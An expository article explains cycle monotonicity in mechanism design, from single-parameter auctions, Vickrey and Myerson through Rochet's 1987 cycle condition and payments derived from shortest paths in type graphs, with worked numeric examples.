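# Cycle monotonicity for mechanisms with one-number types and win-or-lose outcomes

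## Agents with one private number and outcomes they win or lose

Cycle monotonicity is a condition from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for a joint decision when participants hold private information and may lie about it. An auction is the standard example. The seller wants the item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know what it is worth to them, and they will understate or overstate that value if doing so benefits them. A mechanism collects reports from the participants, decides who wins, and charges or pays them. A rule for deciding who wins satisfies cycle monotonicity if some payments exist that make honest reporting optimal.

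Mechanisms in this setting rely heavily on payments to discourage lying. Nisan's 2007 textbook chapter, *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, starts with voting without money and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, if at least three outcomes can occur and voters may rank them in any order, the only rules that nobody can ever manipulate are dictatorships. Payments can make other rules safe from manipulation, because money measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another and a designer can move it between people to offset what they would gain by lying.

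The case treated here is a narrow one. Each agent's private information is a single number, and each agent either wins or loses.

### Types, reports and utility

An agent's *type* is her private number v, the value she places on being selected. She sends the mechanism a *report*, which may or may not equal v. The *allocation rule*, x, turns everybody's reports into a decision about whom to select, and the *payment rule*, p, turns the same reports into an amount that each agent pays. Most of the analysis looks at one agent at a time and holds the reports of the others fixed, so x and p become functions of her report alone. If she reports w, then x(w) is 1 when she is selected and 0 when she is not, and her utility is

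v·x(w) − p(w).

An agent's true type v multiplies the outcome, while her report w determines only which outcome and payment she gets. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (2022) identifies this product form as the useful feature of the setting because it allows a mechanism's outcomes to be studied separately from the agents' types.

Economists call utility of this kind *quasi-linear* because money enters it linearly and separately from everything else. An extra dollar is worth the same to a winner as to a loser, and nobody runs out of cash. Nisan calls the existence of such money a fairly reasonable assumption in many circumstances. Writing the agent's value as v also assumes that it does not depend on what the others know and that she does not care who else wins.

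The running example is an auction of a single item. One agent values the item at 2, 5 or 9, and her two rivals' reports are fixed at 4 and 7. The item goes to the highest report, so she loses if she reports 2 or 5 and wins if she reports 9. Suppose the seller charges a winner 7, the highest rival report, and charges losers nothing. Then she has no reason to lie, whichever of the three values she has. If her value is 9, she earns 9 − 7 = 2 by reporting honestly and 0 by reporting 2 or 5. If her value is 5, she earns 0 by reporting honestly, and reporting 9 would win her the item at a loss of 2. If her value is 2, reporting 9 would win her the item at a loss of 5.

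### Other problems with the same shape

Many problems that look more complicated than an auction reduce to this form. In Nisan's definition, each agent has a publicly known set of winning outcomes, and she values every outcome in that set at v and every other outcome at 0. The full set of outcomes can therefore be very large, as long as each agent distinguishes only between winning and losing outcomes.

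Suppose a buyer wants to connect all the points of a network using as few links as possible. The buyer needs a spanning tree, which is a set of links that joins every point and contains no loop. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) considers this problem on a network of k points in which a different agent owns the link between each pair. There are k to the power k − 2 possible trees. With ten points, there are 45 agents and 100 million trees. The owner of a link cares only whether the chosen tree uses it, so she is indifferent among the about 20 million trees that do.

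Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget and receives proposals with known costs. Each applicant privately knows what funding would be worth to her, and the foundation may fund any set of proposals that fits the budget. *Two-way Greedy* (Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre, 2020) describes problems of this sort as *set systems*. A set system is a collection of elements, each controlled by one agent, together with a list of the subsets that the mechanism may choose. In a single-item auction, the allowed subsets are those with at most one bidder. When a government decides whether to build a bridge for all citizens, the only allowed subsets are the set of all citizens and the empty set.

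Some problems have one-number types but outcomes other than just winning or losing. In the search-advertising auctions that Goldner (2023) lists among her examples in *Myerson's Lemma*, an advertiser has one private value per click, but the slots on the page attract different numbers of clicks, so she can win more or less. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001), likewise let a mechanism assign an agent any amount of work. The terminology also varies. *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited* (2022) notes that Archer and Tardos write "one-parameter" and "load" where another author writes "single-parameter" and "allocation". Computer scientists often call the allocation rule the algorithm.

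### The incentive constraint

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if truthful reporting is at least as good for each agent as any other report, whatever the others report. "Truthful" and "incentive compatible" usually mean the same thing in this literature. For one agent, with the reports of the others fixed, the definition comes down to one inequality for each ordered pair of types. An agent of type v must not gain by reporting w:

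v·x(v) − p(v) ≥ v·x(w) − p(w).

The same must hold with the roles exchanged, since the agent might really be of type w and consider reporting v:

w·x(w) − p(w) ≥ w·x(v) − p(v).

The inequalities are weak. An agent who does equally well by lying counts as having no reason to lie.

Three types give six such constraints. In the auction above, reports of 2 and 5 both lose, so the two constraints between those types force their payments to be equal, because if one losing report were cheaper, every loser would send it. Adding the same amount to all of an agent's payments doesn't affect the constraints, since it appears on both sides of every inequality, so we can set the losing payment to 0. Only the price of winning, p(9), is left to determine. An agent of type 9 must be willing to pay it, so p(9) ≤ 9. An agent of type 5 must not gain by reporting 9, so p(9) ≥ 5, and then an agent of type 2 can't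 gain by it either. Any price from 5 to 9 therefore satisfies all six constraints.

That range includes 9, which is what the agent would pay if the seller charged the winner her own report. Nisan uses this payment rule as an example of one that fails. It doesn't fail at these rival reports, but it does if the rivals report 3 and 4, because an agent of type 9 can then report 5, still win, and pay 5 instead of 9. The definition requires its condition to hold "whatever the others report", so it excludes this mechanism. Giving the item away for free fails even at the original rival reports, where an agent of type 2 would report 9 and gain 2.

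An allocation rule is *implementable* if some payment rule turns it into a strategyproof mechanism. (Later uses of the word for other incentive conditions will name the condition.) Not every allocation rule is implementable. Goldner contrasts the usual auction with one that awards the item to the second-highest report. With rivals at 4 and 7, the agent in the running example then loses at 2, wins at 5 and loses again at 9. Type 5 must prefer winning to reporting 9 and losing, which requires p(5) − p(9) ≤ 5. Type 9 must prefer losing to reporting 5 and winning, which requires p(5) − p(9) ≥ 9. No payments satisfy both inequalities, so this allocation rule is not implementable.

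### Why look at the allocation rule alone

The last argument took two lines because there were only three types and one set of rival reports. In general, the payments are an unknown function with one value to find for each profile of reports, and the constraints link these values. With a hundred types, one agent has 9,900 constraints for each fixed set of reports by the others. It would be hard for a designer to search for an algorithm and payments at the same time.

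The designer would rather choose the algorithm first. In many problems she cares about finding a cheap spanning tree or a good set of proposals, and, as Archer and Tardos put it, the payments exist only to induce the agents to tell the truth. If a condition involves only x and guarantees that suitable payments exist, she can design the algorithm to satisfy it and work out the payments afterward.

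The separation matters partly because designers don't always want the outcome with the greatest total value, the goal for which general payment formulas have long existed. Nisan gives several reasons. The designer may care about revenue, fairness, or finishing a set of jobs early. She may also want the greatest total value but be unable to compute that outcome in reasonable time. She then needs an approximation algorithm, which is a different allocation rule with its own incentives. Archer and Tardos faced this problem when assigning jobs to machines with privately known speeds (a setting with more than two outcomes per agent). The standard approximation algorithms guaranteed a finishing time within a factor of two of the best possible, or closer, but no payments could make them truthful. Archer and Tardos had to devise another algorithm, which guaranteed a factor of three.

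Considering only mechanisms that ask agents for their types directly loses no generality at this stage. Suppose that a longer procedure, with rounds of bidding, gives every agent a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The designer can instead collect the types and play those strategies on the agents' behalf, with the same outcomes and payments. Nisan proves this result, the revelation principle. It no longer holds when agents find some procedures easier to understand than others, and the order of the questions then becomes part of the design.

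### Costs as negative values

Much of the literature is about buying rather than selling and states its results in terms of costs. Here a cost is a negative value, so a link owner who would spend 3 if the buyer used her link has v = −3. A payment to her is a negative p. If the buyer selects her and pays her 5, her utility is −3 + 5 = 2.

Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *New Constructions of Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, give an example in costs that shows the translation to values. A buyer wants the cheapest route between two points, and a direct link competes with a longer route. Every link has either a low or a high cost, say 1 or 3, and the buyer pays the high cost, 3, to the owner of each link on the chosen route. In values, the types are −1 and −3. A selected owner of type −1 earns 2, and a selected owner of type −3 earns 0. Lower cost means higher value, so the order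 of the types reverses, and the same result may be stated with "decreasing" in one paper and "increasing" in another.

### A few types or a whole interval

The link owners have two possible types, and the bidder in the running example has three. Nisan's definition instead lets the type be any number between two limits. This difference often doesn't affect which rules are implementable, but it does affect the payments. With values of 2, 5 and 9, every winning price from 5 to 9 worked. Suppose instead that the agent's value could be any number from 0 to 10, and that the agent wins when it is above 7. An agent with a value just above 7 must be willing to pay the price and one with a value just below 7 must be unwilling, so the price has to be exactly 7. Nisan makes the same point with whole-number values, where payments can shift slightly without giving anyone a reason to lie.

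Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre describe the gap in terms of reports. On a finite set, the most extreme winning report and the most extreme losing report do not meet, so the threshold between winning and losing is not unique. In the example, these reports are 9 and 5, and any number between them could be the threshold. Proofs that rely on a unique threshold therefore do not carry over directly to finite sets. An advantage of finite sets is that one can draw all the constraints.

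### Graphs, weights and cycles

A *directed graph* is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by arrows, called edges. An edge from one node to another does not imply an edge back. An *edge weight* is a number, possibly negative, assigned to an edge. A *cycle* is a route that follows the edges and returns to where it began, and its weight is the sum of its edge weights.

To draw the incentive constraints of one agent, with the other reports fixed, take her possible types as the nodes. The edge from v to w stands for an agent of type v who reports w. Moving the payments in the first constraint to one side gives

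p(v) − p(w) ≤ v·(x(v) − x(w)),

and the right-hand side, which contains no payments, is the weight of the edge. It is the value that type v gives up, before payments, by reporting w. A negative weight means that the lie gains her value, as when a type that should lose reports a type that wins.

The six edges of the running example have these weights under the two allocation rules, with the rivals at 4 and 7:

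| True type → report | Highest report wins | Second-highest report wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 → 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 → 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 → 9 | −5 | 5 |
| 9 → 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 → 5 | 9 | −9 |

Three nodes allow three cycles of two edges and two cycles of three edges. Under the usual auction rule, the cycle from 5 to 9 and back has weight −5 + 9 = 4, and the cycle from 2 to 5 to 9 to 2 has weight 0 − 5 + 9 = 4. Under the second-highest rule, for which no payments exist, the first of these cycles has weight 5 − 9 = −4. Cycle monotonicity is a condition on the signs of such sums. If the types fill an interval, the graph has infinitely many nodes, but each cycle still has finitely many edges and the sums work in the same way.

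## Monotone rules and threshold prices, 1961 to 1981

Economists had a complete account of one-number types several years before anyone stated a condition on cycles. In that account, raising a report should never turn a winner into a loser, and a winner should pay the lowest report that would still have won. The pricing idea came first, in a proposal for sealed-bid auctions.

### The second-price auction

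In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Each bidder therefore wants to bid less than her value, and how much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) solved this problem for a simple case, in which each of N bidders has a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to a common maximum. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of her value, so with three bidders, one who values the item at 9 bids 6. When the bidders differ from one another, or some misjudge the competition, the item may go to someone who values it less than a losing bidder does.

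An open auction with rising bids avoids the guessing. Bidding stops at about the second-highest value, when only one bidder is still interested, and she gets the item at that price. Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid procedure with the same result, in which the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder should then bid her value. Bidding less can't lower the price she pays if she wins, and it may lose her the item when the price is below her value. Bidding more can only add wins at prices above her value. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces auctions of this kind back to nineteenth-century stamp collecting, so Vickrey's contribution was the analysis rather than the format.

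In the running example, with rivals at 4 and 7, the price of 7 is also the agent's *critical value*, the report at which she goes from losing to winning. It depends on her rivals' reports, not her own, so she cannot influence it.

Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, and found that bidders would then bid more than their values. In the example, a winner would pay 4. An agent of type 5 would lose if she reported honestly, but she could report 9, win the item and gain 1. The price of 4 is right if the seller has two identical items and each bidder wants only one. The agent then has to beat only the rival at 4, so 4 is her critical value. With m items, every winner should pay the (m + 1)th-highest bid.

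This kind of pricing removes the bidders' reasons to lie, but not the seller's. Vickrey warned that a seller could raise the price by planting a late bid just below the highest one, and he suggested that a trustworthy third party collect the bids.

### Preferences that cross only once

In a *screening model*, someone who lacks information offers a menu, and other people's choices from it reveal what they know. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, treated income tax this way. Each person has an ability n and produces ny by working for a time y. The tax depends on her output, not on n itself. The government sets how much she may consume at each level of output, and she chooses the level she likes best.

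Mirrlees assumed that the longer someone already works, the more extra consumption she needs to make up for working one per cent more. If two people have the same output and the same consumption, the abler one works less time, so she needs less extra consumption to make up for producing one per cent more. For each person, a curve connects the combinations of output and consumption that she finds equally good. The abler person's curve is flatter wherever the two curves meet, so they cross at most once. Economists call this the *single-crossing condition*, or the *Spence–Mirrlees condition* after Mirrlees and Michael Spence. It ensures that abler people choose to produce at least as much as less able ones.

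Utility of the form v·x − p always satisfies the condition. An agent of type v will pay up to v for each extra unit of x, so a higher type will pay more for the same increase. If an agent of type 5 is willing to pay 4 to win, so is an agent of type 9.

Mirrlees also showed how to recover people's utilities from their choices. The rate at which utility rises with ability depends only on a person's ability, consumption and working time, because the slope of the tax schedule cancels out. Adding up these rates from the lowest ability upward gives each person's utility. The payment formula for auctions comes from the same step.

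### Myerson's result and a direct proof

In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) looked for the auction that earns a seller the most on average from a single object. The seller doesn't know the bidders' values but knows how likely each value is, and one bidder's value carries no information about another's. Myerson first had to determine which auctions are possible. He showed that payments can make honest reporting an equilibrium exactly when each bidder's chance of winning never falls as her value rises.

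Myerson's equilibrium requires honesty to be optimal only on average, when rivals are also honest, whereas strategyproofness requires it to be optimal against every set of rival reports. The same reasoning still works if we hold the rival reports fixed. It shows that when each agent either wins or loses, an allocation rule is implementable exactly when it is *monotone*, meaning that an agent who wins still wins if she raises her report while the others keep theirs the same.

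To see that monotonicity is necessary, suppose that suitable payments exist. Take any two types v and w, and add the two incentive constraints that keep each from reporting the other. Both payments appear on both sides of the sum, so they cancel, which leaves

(v − w)·(x(v) − x(w)) ≥ 0.

If type v is higher than type w, then x(v) can't be lower than x(w), so v wins whenever w wins. An auction that awards the item to the second-highest report fails this test, because type 5 can win where type 9 would lose.

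Conversely, suppose the rule is monotone and the others' reports are fixed. If the agent wins with some reports and loses with others, every winning report is higher than every losing one. Some critical value c therefore has only losing reports below it and only winning reports above it. If the set of types is finite, c can be any number between the highest losing report and the lowest winning one. Let the agent pay c if she wins and nothing if she loses.

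Winning now gives her v − c and losing gives her 0, whatever she reports. An honest report wins when v is above c and loses when v is below c, which is the outcome she prefers in each case. At v = c she is indifferent, so it doesn't matter whether the rule selects her. If her report never affects whether she wins, a payment of zero works.

### Paying for a chance of winning

Myerson's auctions may include lotteries, so that x(v) can be any probability from 0 to 1. The payment then takes more work to find. Write u(v) for the utility v·x(v) − p(v) of an honest agent. For a type v above w, the same two constraints give

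(v − w)·x(w) ≤ u(v) − u(w) ≤ (v − w)·x(v).

*Preliminary notes on auction design* points out that, geometrically, the inequality on the left means the graph of u never falls below the line through (w, u(w)) with slope x(w).

Myerson applied the two inequalities over short steps between one type and another. The chance of winning at the lower end of a step limits the rise in utility from below, and the chance at the upper end limits it from above. As the steps shrink, the total of the lower limits and the total of the upper limits approach the same number, the area under x. If the possible types start at 0, the payment must therefore be

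p(v) = p(0) + v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

For a rule without lotteries and with p(0) = 0, a winner pays the critical value c under this formula. Below c, the chance of winning is 0, so the payment is 0. For a value v above c, the area under x between 0 and v is v − c, so the payment is v − (v − c) = c. For example, an agent with a value of 9 who wins above 7 pays 9 − 2 = 7.

Suppose instead that the agent wins with probability one half if she reports between 4 and 7, and wins for certain if she reports above 7. At a value of 9 the area is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, so she pays 9 − 3.5 = 5.5, which is half of 4 plus half of 7. For each increase in her chance of winning, she pays the size of the increase times the value at which it occurs.

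The allocation rule and the utility of each bidder's lowest type determine the seller's expected revenue, a result that economists call *revenue equivalence*. So she only has to find the best monotone rule, without choosing payments separately. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a seller with no use for the object herself, Myerson found that the best auction is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50. With a single bidder, it earns 25 on average. The seller sometimes keeps an object that a bidder wants, which wastes value but lets her charge more when she does sell.

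The optimal auction can pass over the highest bidder. When values are evenly spread, Myerson gives each bidder a priority equal to twice her report minus her highest possible value, and the bidder with the highest priority wins if that priority is positive. Suppose one bidder's values run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 60. If they report 60 and 45, their priorities are 20 and 30, so the second bidder wins despite her lower report. She pays her critical value of 40, the report at which her priority would equal her rival's. For some other distributions, the general version of this formula gives priorities that sometimes fall as the report rises. To keep the rule monotone, Myerson flattened the priorities where this happened.

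### Algorithms that settle for less than the best outcome

Computer scientists reached the same result because they were working on auctions whose best outcome nobody could compute quickly. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, studied sales of many goods at once to *single-minded* bidders. Such a bidder wants one particular bundle, and values any set of goods that contains it at v and every other set at 0. Some real bidders have roughly these preferences. In New Zealand's sales of timber harvesting rights, for example, a typical bidder wanted all the locations in one area.

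Even with these bidders, finding the compatible bids with the greatest total value is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Lehmann and colleagues proposed a *greedy* algorithm, which ranks the bids, goes down the list, and accepts each bid that doesn't conflict with one it has already accepted. If it ranks bids by their amount divided by the square root of the number of goods in the bundle, the accepted bids are worth at least 1/√k of the best possible total, where k is the number of goods for sale.

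The standard payments no longer guarantee that truthful bidding is best when the algorithm only approximates the optimal allocation. In their example, Red bids 10 for good a, Blue bids 8 for good b, and Green bids 19 for both. The algorithm considers bids in order of amount per good, so it accepts Red's bid (10), rejects Green's (9.5) because good a is taken, and accepts Blue's (8). The usual formula charges a winner the value that the others lose because she takes part. Without Red, Green would get goods worth 19, and with Red, the others get only Blue's 8. Red would therefore pay 11 for something worth 10, and would have done better to bid 9 and lose.

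Charging each winner its critical value fixes this. Red stays ahead of Green with any bid above 9.5, so Red pays 9.5. Blue pays nothing because Red's bid blocks Green's no matter how little Blue bids. The algorithm is monotone because raising a winning bid can only move it up the list, where the bids accepted before it are all ones it was already compatible with. Lehmann and colleagues also allowed bidders to lie about which bundle they want, which required further conditions. They presented those conditions as sufficient for truthfulness and left an exact characterization to later work.

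Archer and Tardos argued that this problem, despite its two-part bids, can be reduced to a single number and is a special case of their theorem. They stated the theorem in terms of costs and amounts of work. Truthful payments exist exactly when an agent's work never increases as her reported cost rises. In terms of values, this condition is Myerson's monotonicity, with an amount of work in place of a probability.

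The theorem also shows what was wrong with one of the standard scheduling algorithms that had to be abandoned. When a greedy scheduler assigns jobs of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1 to two machines of almost equal speed, the large job goes to the faster machine and both small ones go to the slower machine. The slower machine ends up with 2.2 units of work and the faster one with 2, so a machine could get more work by claiming to be slightly slower than the other.

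Archer and Tardos also worked out when payments can guarantee that truthful agents never lose money. For a supplier who is either hired or not, the guarantee requires that she lose the job if she reports a high enough cost. If costs have no upper limit and she owns a bridge on every possible route, the buyer must hire her whatever cost she reports. All her winning reports must earn the same payment, and no single payment covers every cost she might have.

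In *A Sufficient Condition for Truthfulness with Single Parameter Agents*, Andelman and Mansour later connected this work with the screening models. Their condition extends both the Spence–Mirrlees condition and the theorem of Archer and Tardos, and covers agents whose value for each outcome is a more general function of one number.

### An objection to the proofs of uniqueness

In *Characterization of incentive compatible single-parameter mechanisms revisited*, Krzysztof Apt and Jan Heering accepted that an allocation rule has truthful payments exactly when it is monotone. A further claim is that any two truthful payment rules for the same allocation rule differ only by a constant. Apt and Heering found no adequate proof of this claim in Archer and Tardos, Nisan's 2007 chapter, or Tim Roughgarden's 2016 textbook on algorithmic game theory.

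The usual derivation assumes that x has a slope x′, concludes that the payment has slope v·x′(v), and integrates by parts to reach the formula. This fails for a win-or-lose rule because the rule jumps. If an agent wins above 7, the slope of x is 0 everywhere except at 7, where it doesn't exist, so integrating v·x′(v) gives a winning price of 0 instead of 7. An example of this kind refutes Nisan's argument that the derivation works because a monotone function has a slope almost everywhere. Ruling out jumps doesn't fix the derivation either, because the Cantor function climbs from 0 to 1 without a jump even though its slope is 0 wherever it has one.

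Apt and Heering avoid integration altogether. They take two payment rules that are both truthful for the same x and study the difference between them, G. For any types v < w, the incentive constraints confine the change in each payment to the same range, from v·(x(w) − x(v)) to w·(x(w) − x(v)). The two changes can therefore differ by at most the width of that range:

|G(w) − G(v)| ≤ (w − v)·(x(w) − x(v)).

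As w approaches v, the right-hand side shrinks to zero even if x jumps, so G has no jumps. Dividing by w − v shows that G has slope 0 wherever x is continuous. G is therefore constant between the jumps of x and continuous at them, so it is constant everywhere.

This completes the proof if x has only finitely many jumps in any bounded interval. But a monotone function can have infinitely many, even one at every rational number. Apt and Heering rely on a theorem of Goldowski and Tonelli from around 1930 for such functions. Under this theorem, a continuous function with slope 0 at all but countably many points is constant.

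The result was sound, and the gap was only in the proofs that computer scientists cited. Apt and Heering note that textbooks by Krishna and Börgers had already proved uniqueness with a more advanced theory of integration. Myerson's argument with short steps also avoids the gap, because it never uses the slope of x. Win-or-lose rules on an interval require no calculus, because once the payment for losing is fixed, the types just above and below c leave only one price for winning.

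### Types without an order

These proofs depend on ranking types from low to high. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation*, note that Myerson's condition applies only when a single real number determines an agent's type. In one of their examples, one type values three outcomes at 0, 55 and 70, and another values them at 0, 40 and 75. Neither type is higher, because each values one outcome more than the other type does.

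Adding the incentive constraints of two types still cancels the payments and gives a test for that pair. But reports no longer lie on a line, so a report cannot simply be raised until the agent wins, and there is no critical value to charge. Nor does passing the test for every pair guarantee that some payments make the rule truthful. The example includes a third type, with values of 0, 60 and 85, and an allocation rule that passes the test for all three pairs even though no payments make it truthful.

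## Rochet's cycle condition of 1987 and the payments it yields

When types have no order, comparing them two at a time cannot show whether a rule is implementable, so a general test has to involve several types at once. Jean-Charles Rochet gave one in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). He allowed types and outcomes of any kind, assumed only quasi-linear utility, and proved that an allocation rule is implementable if and only if no cycle of misreports has negative total weight.

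### The type graph

The *type graph* has the same nodes and edges as before, one node for each type and one edge for each possible lie, but the weights must now allow for outcomes of any kind. Let b(t, a) be the value that an agent of type t places on outcome a, let f(t) be the outcome when she reports t, and let p(t) be what she then pays. She has no reason to report s instead of t if

p(t) − p(s) ≤ b(t, f(t)) − b(t, f(s)).

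The right-hand side is the weight of the edge from t to s. If the agent's type is a number v and she either wins or loses, this weight is v·(x(v) − x(w)). Each agent has a separate graph for each set of reports by the others, and the rule must satisfy the cycle condition on all of them. Some authors draw each arrow from the lie to the truth instead, as Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2008) do in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*. That reverses every cycle but doesn't change its weight.

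The three types from the example of Bikhchandani and colleagues show why longer cycles matter. Suppose the rule gives each type a different outcome:

| Type | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | C |

The three cycles of two edges have weights 5, 10 and 5, so every pair passes. But the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 to 1 has weight −55 − 25 + 75 = −5. In terms of prices, type 1 will choose A over B only if B costs at least 55 more, and type 2 will choose B over C only if C costs at least 25 more. C must therefore cost at least 80 more than A, but type 3 is willing to pay only 75 more.

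### Why a negative cycle rules out payments

The general proof adds up the constraints in the same way. Suppose that some payments make the rule truthful, and take any cycle t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, t₁. Each of its edges has a constraint:

p(t₁) − p(t₂) ≤ weight of the edge from t₁ to t₂,

p(t₂) − p(t₃) ≤ weight of the edge from t₂ to t₃,

and so on, up to p(tₖ) − p(t₁). Each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides add up to zero. The right-hand sides add up to the weight of the cycle, which therefore cannot be negative.

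In the running example, suppose a rule selects the agent when she reports 2 or 9 but not when she reports 5. The edge from 2 to 5 has weight 2, because type 2 would give up the item by reporting 5. The edge from 5 to 2 has weight −5, because type 5 would gain the item by reporting 2. The cycle from 2 to 5 and back has weight 2 − 5 = −3, so no payments can make truthful reporting optimal. Type 2 would report truthfully only if winning cost at most 2 more than losing, and type 5 only if it cost at least 5 more.

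A single negative cycle can also show that every truthful mechanism falls short of some goal. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) studies auctions in which one bidder's information affects what an item is worth to another. In one example, two bidders each want one of two items, a and b, and only the first bidder has private information, which is either low or high. If low, she values a at 1 and b at 0. If high, she values b at a very large number H and a at slightly more than H + 1. The second bidder's values are such that any deterministic mechanism guaranteeing more than half of the greatest possible total value must give the first bidder a in the low case and b in the high case. The low type would lose 1 in value by reporting high, but the high type would gain slightly more than 1 by reporting low. The cycle is therefore negative,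 so no truthful deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than half.

### Payments from shortest paths

In *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, a retrospective on the note, Rochet (2024) calls this half of the theorem easy and the converse much less obvious. To prove the converse, suppose no cycle is negative and choose any type r as the *base*. The length of a path is the sum of its edge weights, which may be negative. Let p(t) be the length of the shortest path from t to r.

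To check that these payments work, take any two types t and s. One way to get from t to r is to go to s first and then follow the shortest path from there. The shortest path from t can't be longer than this route, so

p(t) ≤ (weight of the edge from t to s) + p(s).

This is exactly the constraint that keeps type t from reporting s.

If the graph had a negative cycle, there would be no shortest path, because a path could get shorter each time it went round the cycle. When no cycle is negative, going round one never shortens a path, so we can ignore paths that visit a node twice. With finitely many types, only finitely many paths remain, so one of them is shortest. The base pays 0, because the shortest path from it to itself has length 0.

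Now suppose that the rivals in the running example report 3 and 4, so that the agent wins if she reports 5 or 9 and loses if she reports 2. The edge from 5 to 2 has weight 5, the edge from 9 to 2 has weight 9, and the edges between 5 and 9 have weight 0, since both types win. With 2 as the base, the direct path from 5 has length 5 and the path through 9 has length 0 + 9 = 9, so p(5) = 5. The direct path from 9 has length 9, but the path through 5 has length 0 + 5 = 5, so p(9) = 5. A seller can't charge type 9 her full value of 9, because she could report 5 and get the item for 5.

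Standard algorithms can check a graph with n nodes for a negative cycle in a number of steps roughly proportional to n³, which is 1,000 for ten types. Shortest-path algorithms then give the payments. Testing the cycles one by one would be slow, because ten types already have more than 1.1 million cycles, even counting only those that visit no node twice.

*Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) proves without a search that a rule which always picks the outcome with the greatest total value has no negative cycle. If the agent's type is t, the total value at f(t) is at least the total at f(s), so she would lose at least as much from a switch to f(s) as the others would gain. Her loss is the weight of the edge from t to s. The others' gains and losses around a cycle add up to zero, so the weights add up to at least zero. The paper then computes the payments from shortest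 distances in the graph.

### How much freedom the payments have

The price of 5 is the highest that works. For any truthful payments, adding the constraints along a path from t to r shows that t's payment exceeds r's by at most the length of that path. Paths in the other direction give a lower limit on this difference. The shortest path from 2 to 5 has length −2, so winning must cost at least 2 more than losing. Every price from 2 to 5 therefore works, including 4, the second-highest report.

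Eden and colleagues adapt Rochet's proof to their setting and get payments at the lower end of this range. They add a dummy node with an edge of weight 0 to every type and charge each type the negative of its distance from the dummy. In the example, the loser pays nothing and both winners pay 2.

Heydenreich and colleagues used the two limits to show that truthful payments are unique up to a constant exactly when, for every s and t, the distance from s to t is the negative of the distance from t to s. In the example, the distances between 5 and 2 are 5 and −2, so the payments are not unique.

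Rochet's theorem also holds for infinitely many types, but then there may be no shortest path from t to the base r. The payment is instead the *infimum* of the path lengths, the greatest number that none of them falls below. This number exists because any path from t to r, followed by the edge from r back to t, forms a cycle. The cycle's length isn't negative, so the path's length is at least minus the weight of that edge. The proof that the payments work still holds, since putting the edge from t to s in front of any path from s gives a path from t.

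Consider the earlier example with values from 0 to 10, where the agent wins above 7, now with 0 as the base. A path from type 9 can go first to another winning type, a step of length 0, and then to 0, a step whose length is that winning type's value. The path through 7.1 therefore has length 7.1, and the path through 7.01 has length 7.01. The infimum of the path lengths is 7, though no path attains it, so type 9 pays 7. In the other direction, the path from 0 to 7 to 9 has length −7, because type 7 still loses. The two distances sum to zero, so no other price is possible.

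Rochet does the same calculation with utilities in place of payments. He adds a fictitious type with zero utility to represent not taking part. Each step from a type s to a type t adds the value that t places on s's outcome minus the value that s places on it. The length of the longest path from the fictitious type to t is the lowest utility that t can have in a truthful mechanism with voluntary participation. In the example, the step from 2 to 5 adds nothing, because type 2 loses, and the step from 5 to 9 adds 9 − 5 = 4. Type 9 therefore has a utility of at least 4, which is exactly what she gets at a price of 5.

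The longest paths also show which lies limit what the seller can charge. At a price of 5, type 9 is indifferent between telling the truth and reporting 5, and type 5 is indifferent between telling the truth and reporting 2. With one-number types that satisfy the Spence–Mirrlees condition, these indifferences always link the types in a single chain from lowest to highest. With several numbers per type, they usually form a branching tree whose shape depends on the allocation rule. A seller looking for the most profitable rule therefore can't know in advance which constraints will matter, and Rochet considers this the main reason such problems are hard.

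### The same proof with other constraints

The proof uses only the fact that each incentive constraint limits the difference between two payments, so it also works for other requirements of this form. *On the Interplay between Incentive Compatibility and Envy Freeness* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) applies it to mechanisms in which no agent would rather have another agent's outcome and payment. The paper uses a larger graph, with a node for each combination of an agent and a full set of reports. Some edges represent lies and the others represent envy, and payments that prevent both exist exactly when the graph has no negative cycle.

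Their main example is a rule for which some payments prevent lying and others prevent envy, but none do both. Suppose agent 1 values a divisible good at 1 or 1.1 and agent 2 values it at 2 or 2.1. Each gets half of it unless both report their lower value, in which case each gets 0.4 and a third agent gets the rest. Agents 1 and 2 always receive equal shares, so to prevent envy they must always pay the same amount. To prevent lying, an agent's payment can't change when her own report changes and her share doesn't. Both agents must therefore pay the same fixed amount whenever they get half. When their shares fall to 0.4, truthfulness requires agent 1's payment to fall by 0.10 to 0.11 and agent 2's by 0.20 to 0.21, so their payments are no longer equal. In the graph, this conflict appears as a negative cycle of eight edges, although no negative cycle consists of lies alone or of envy alone.

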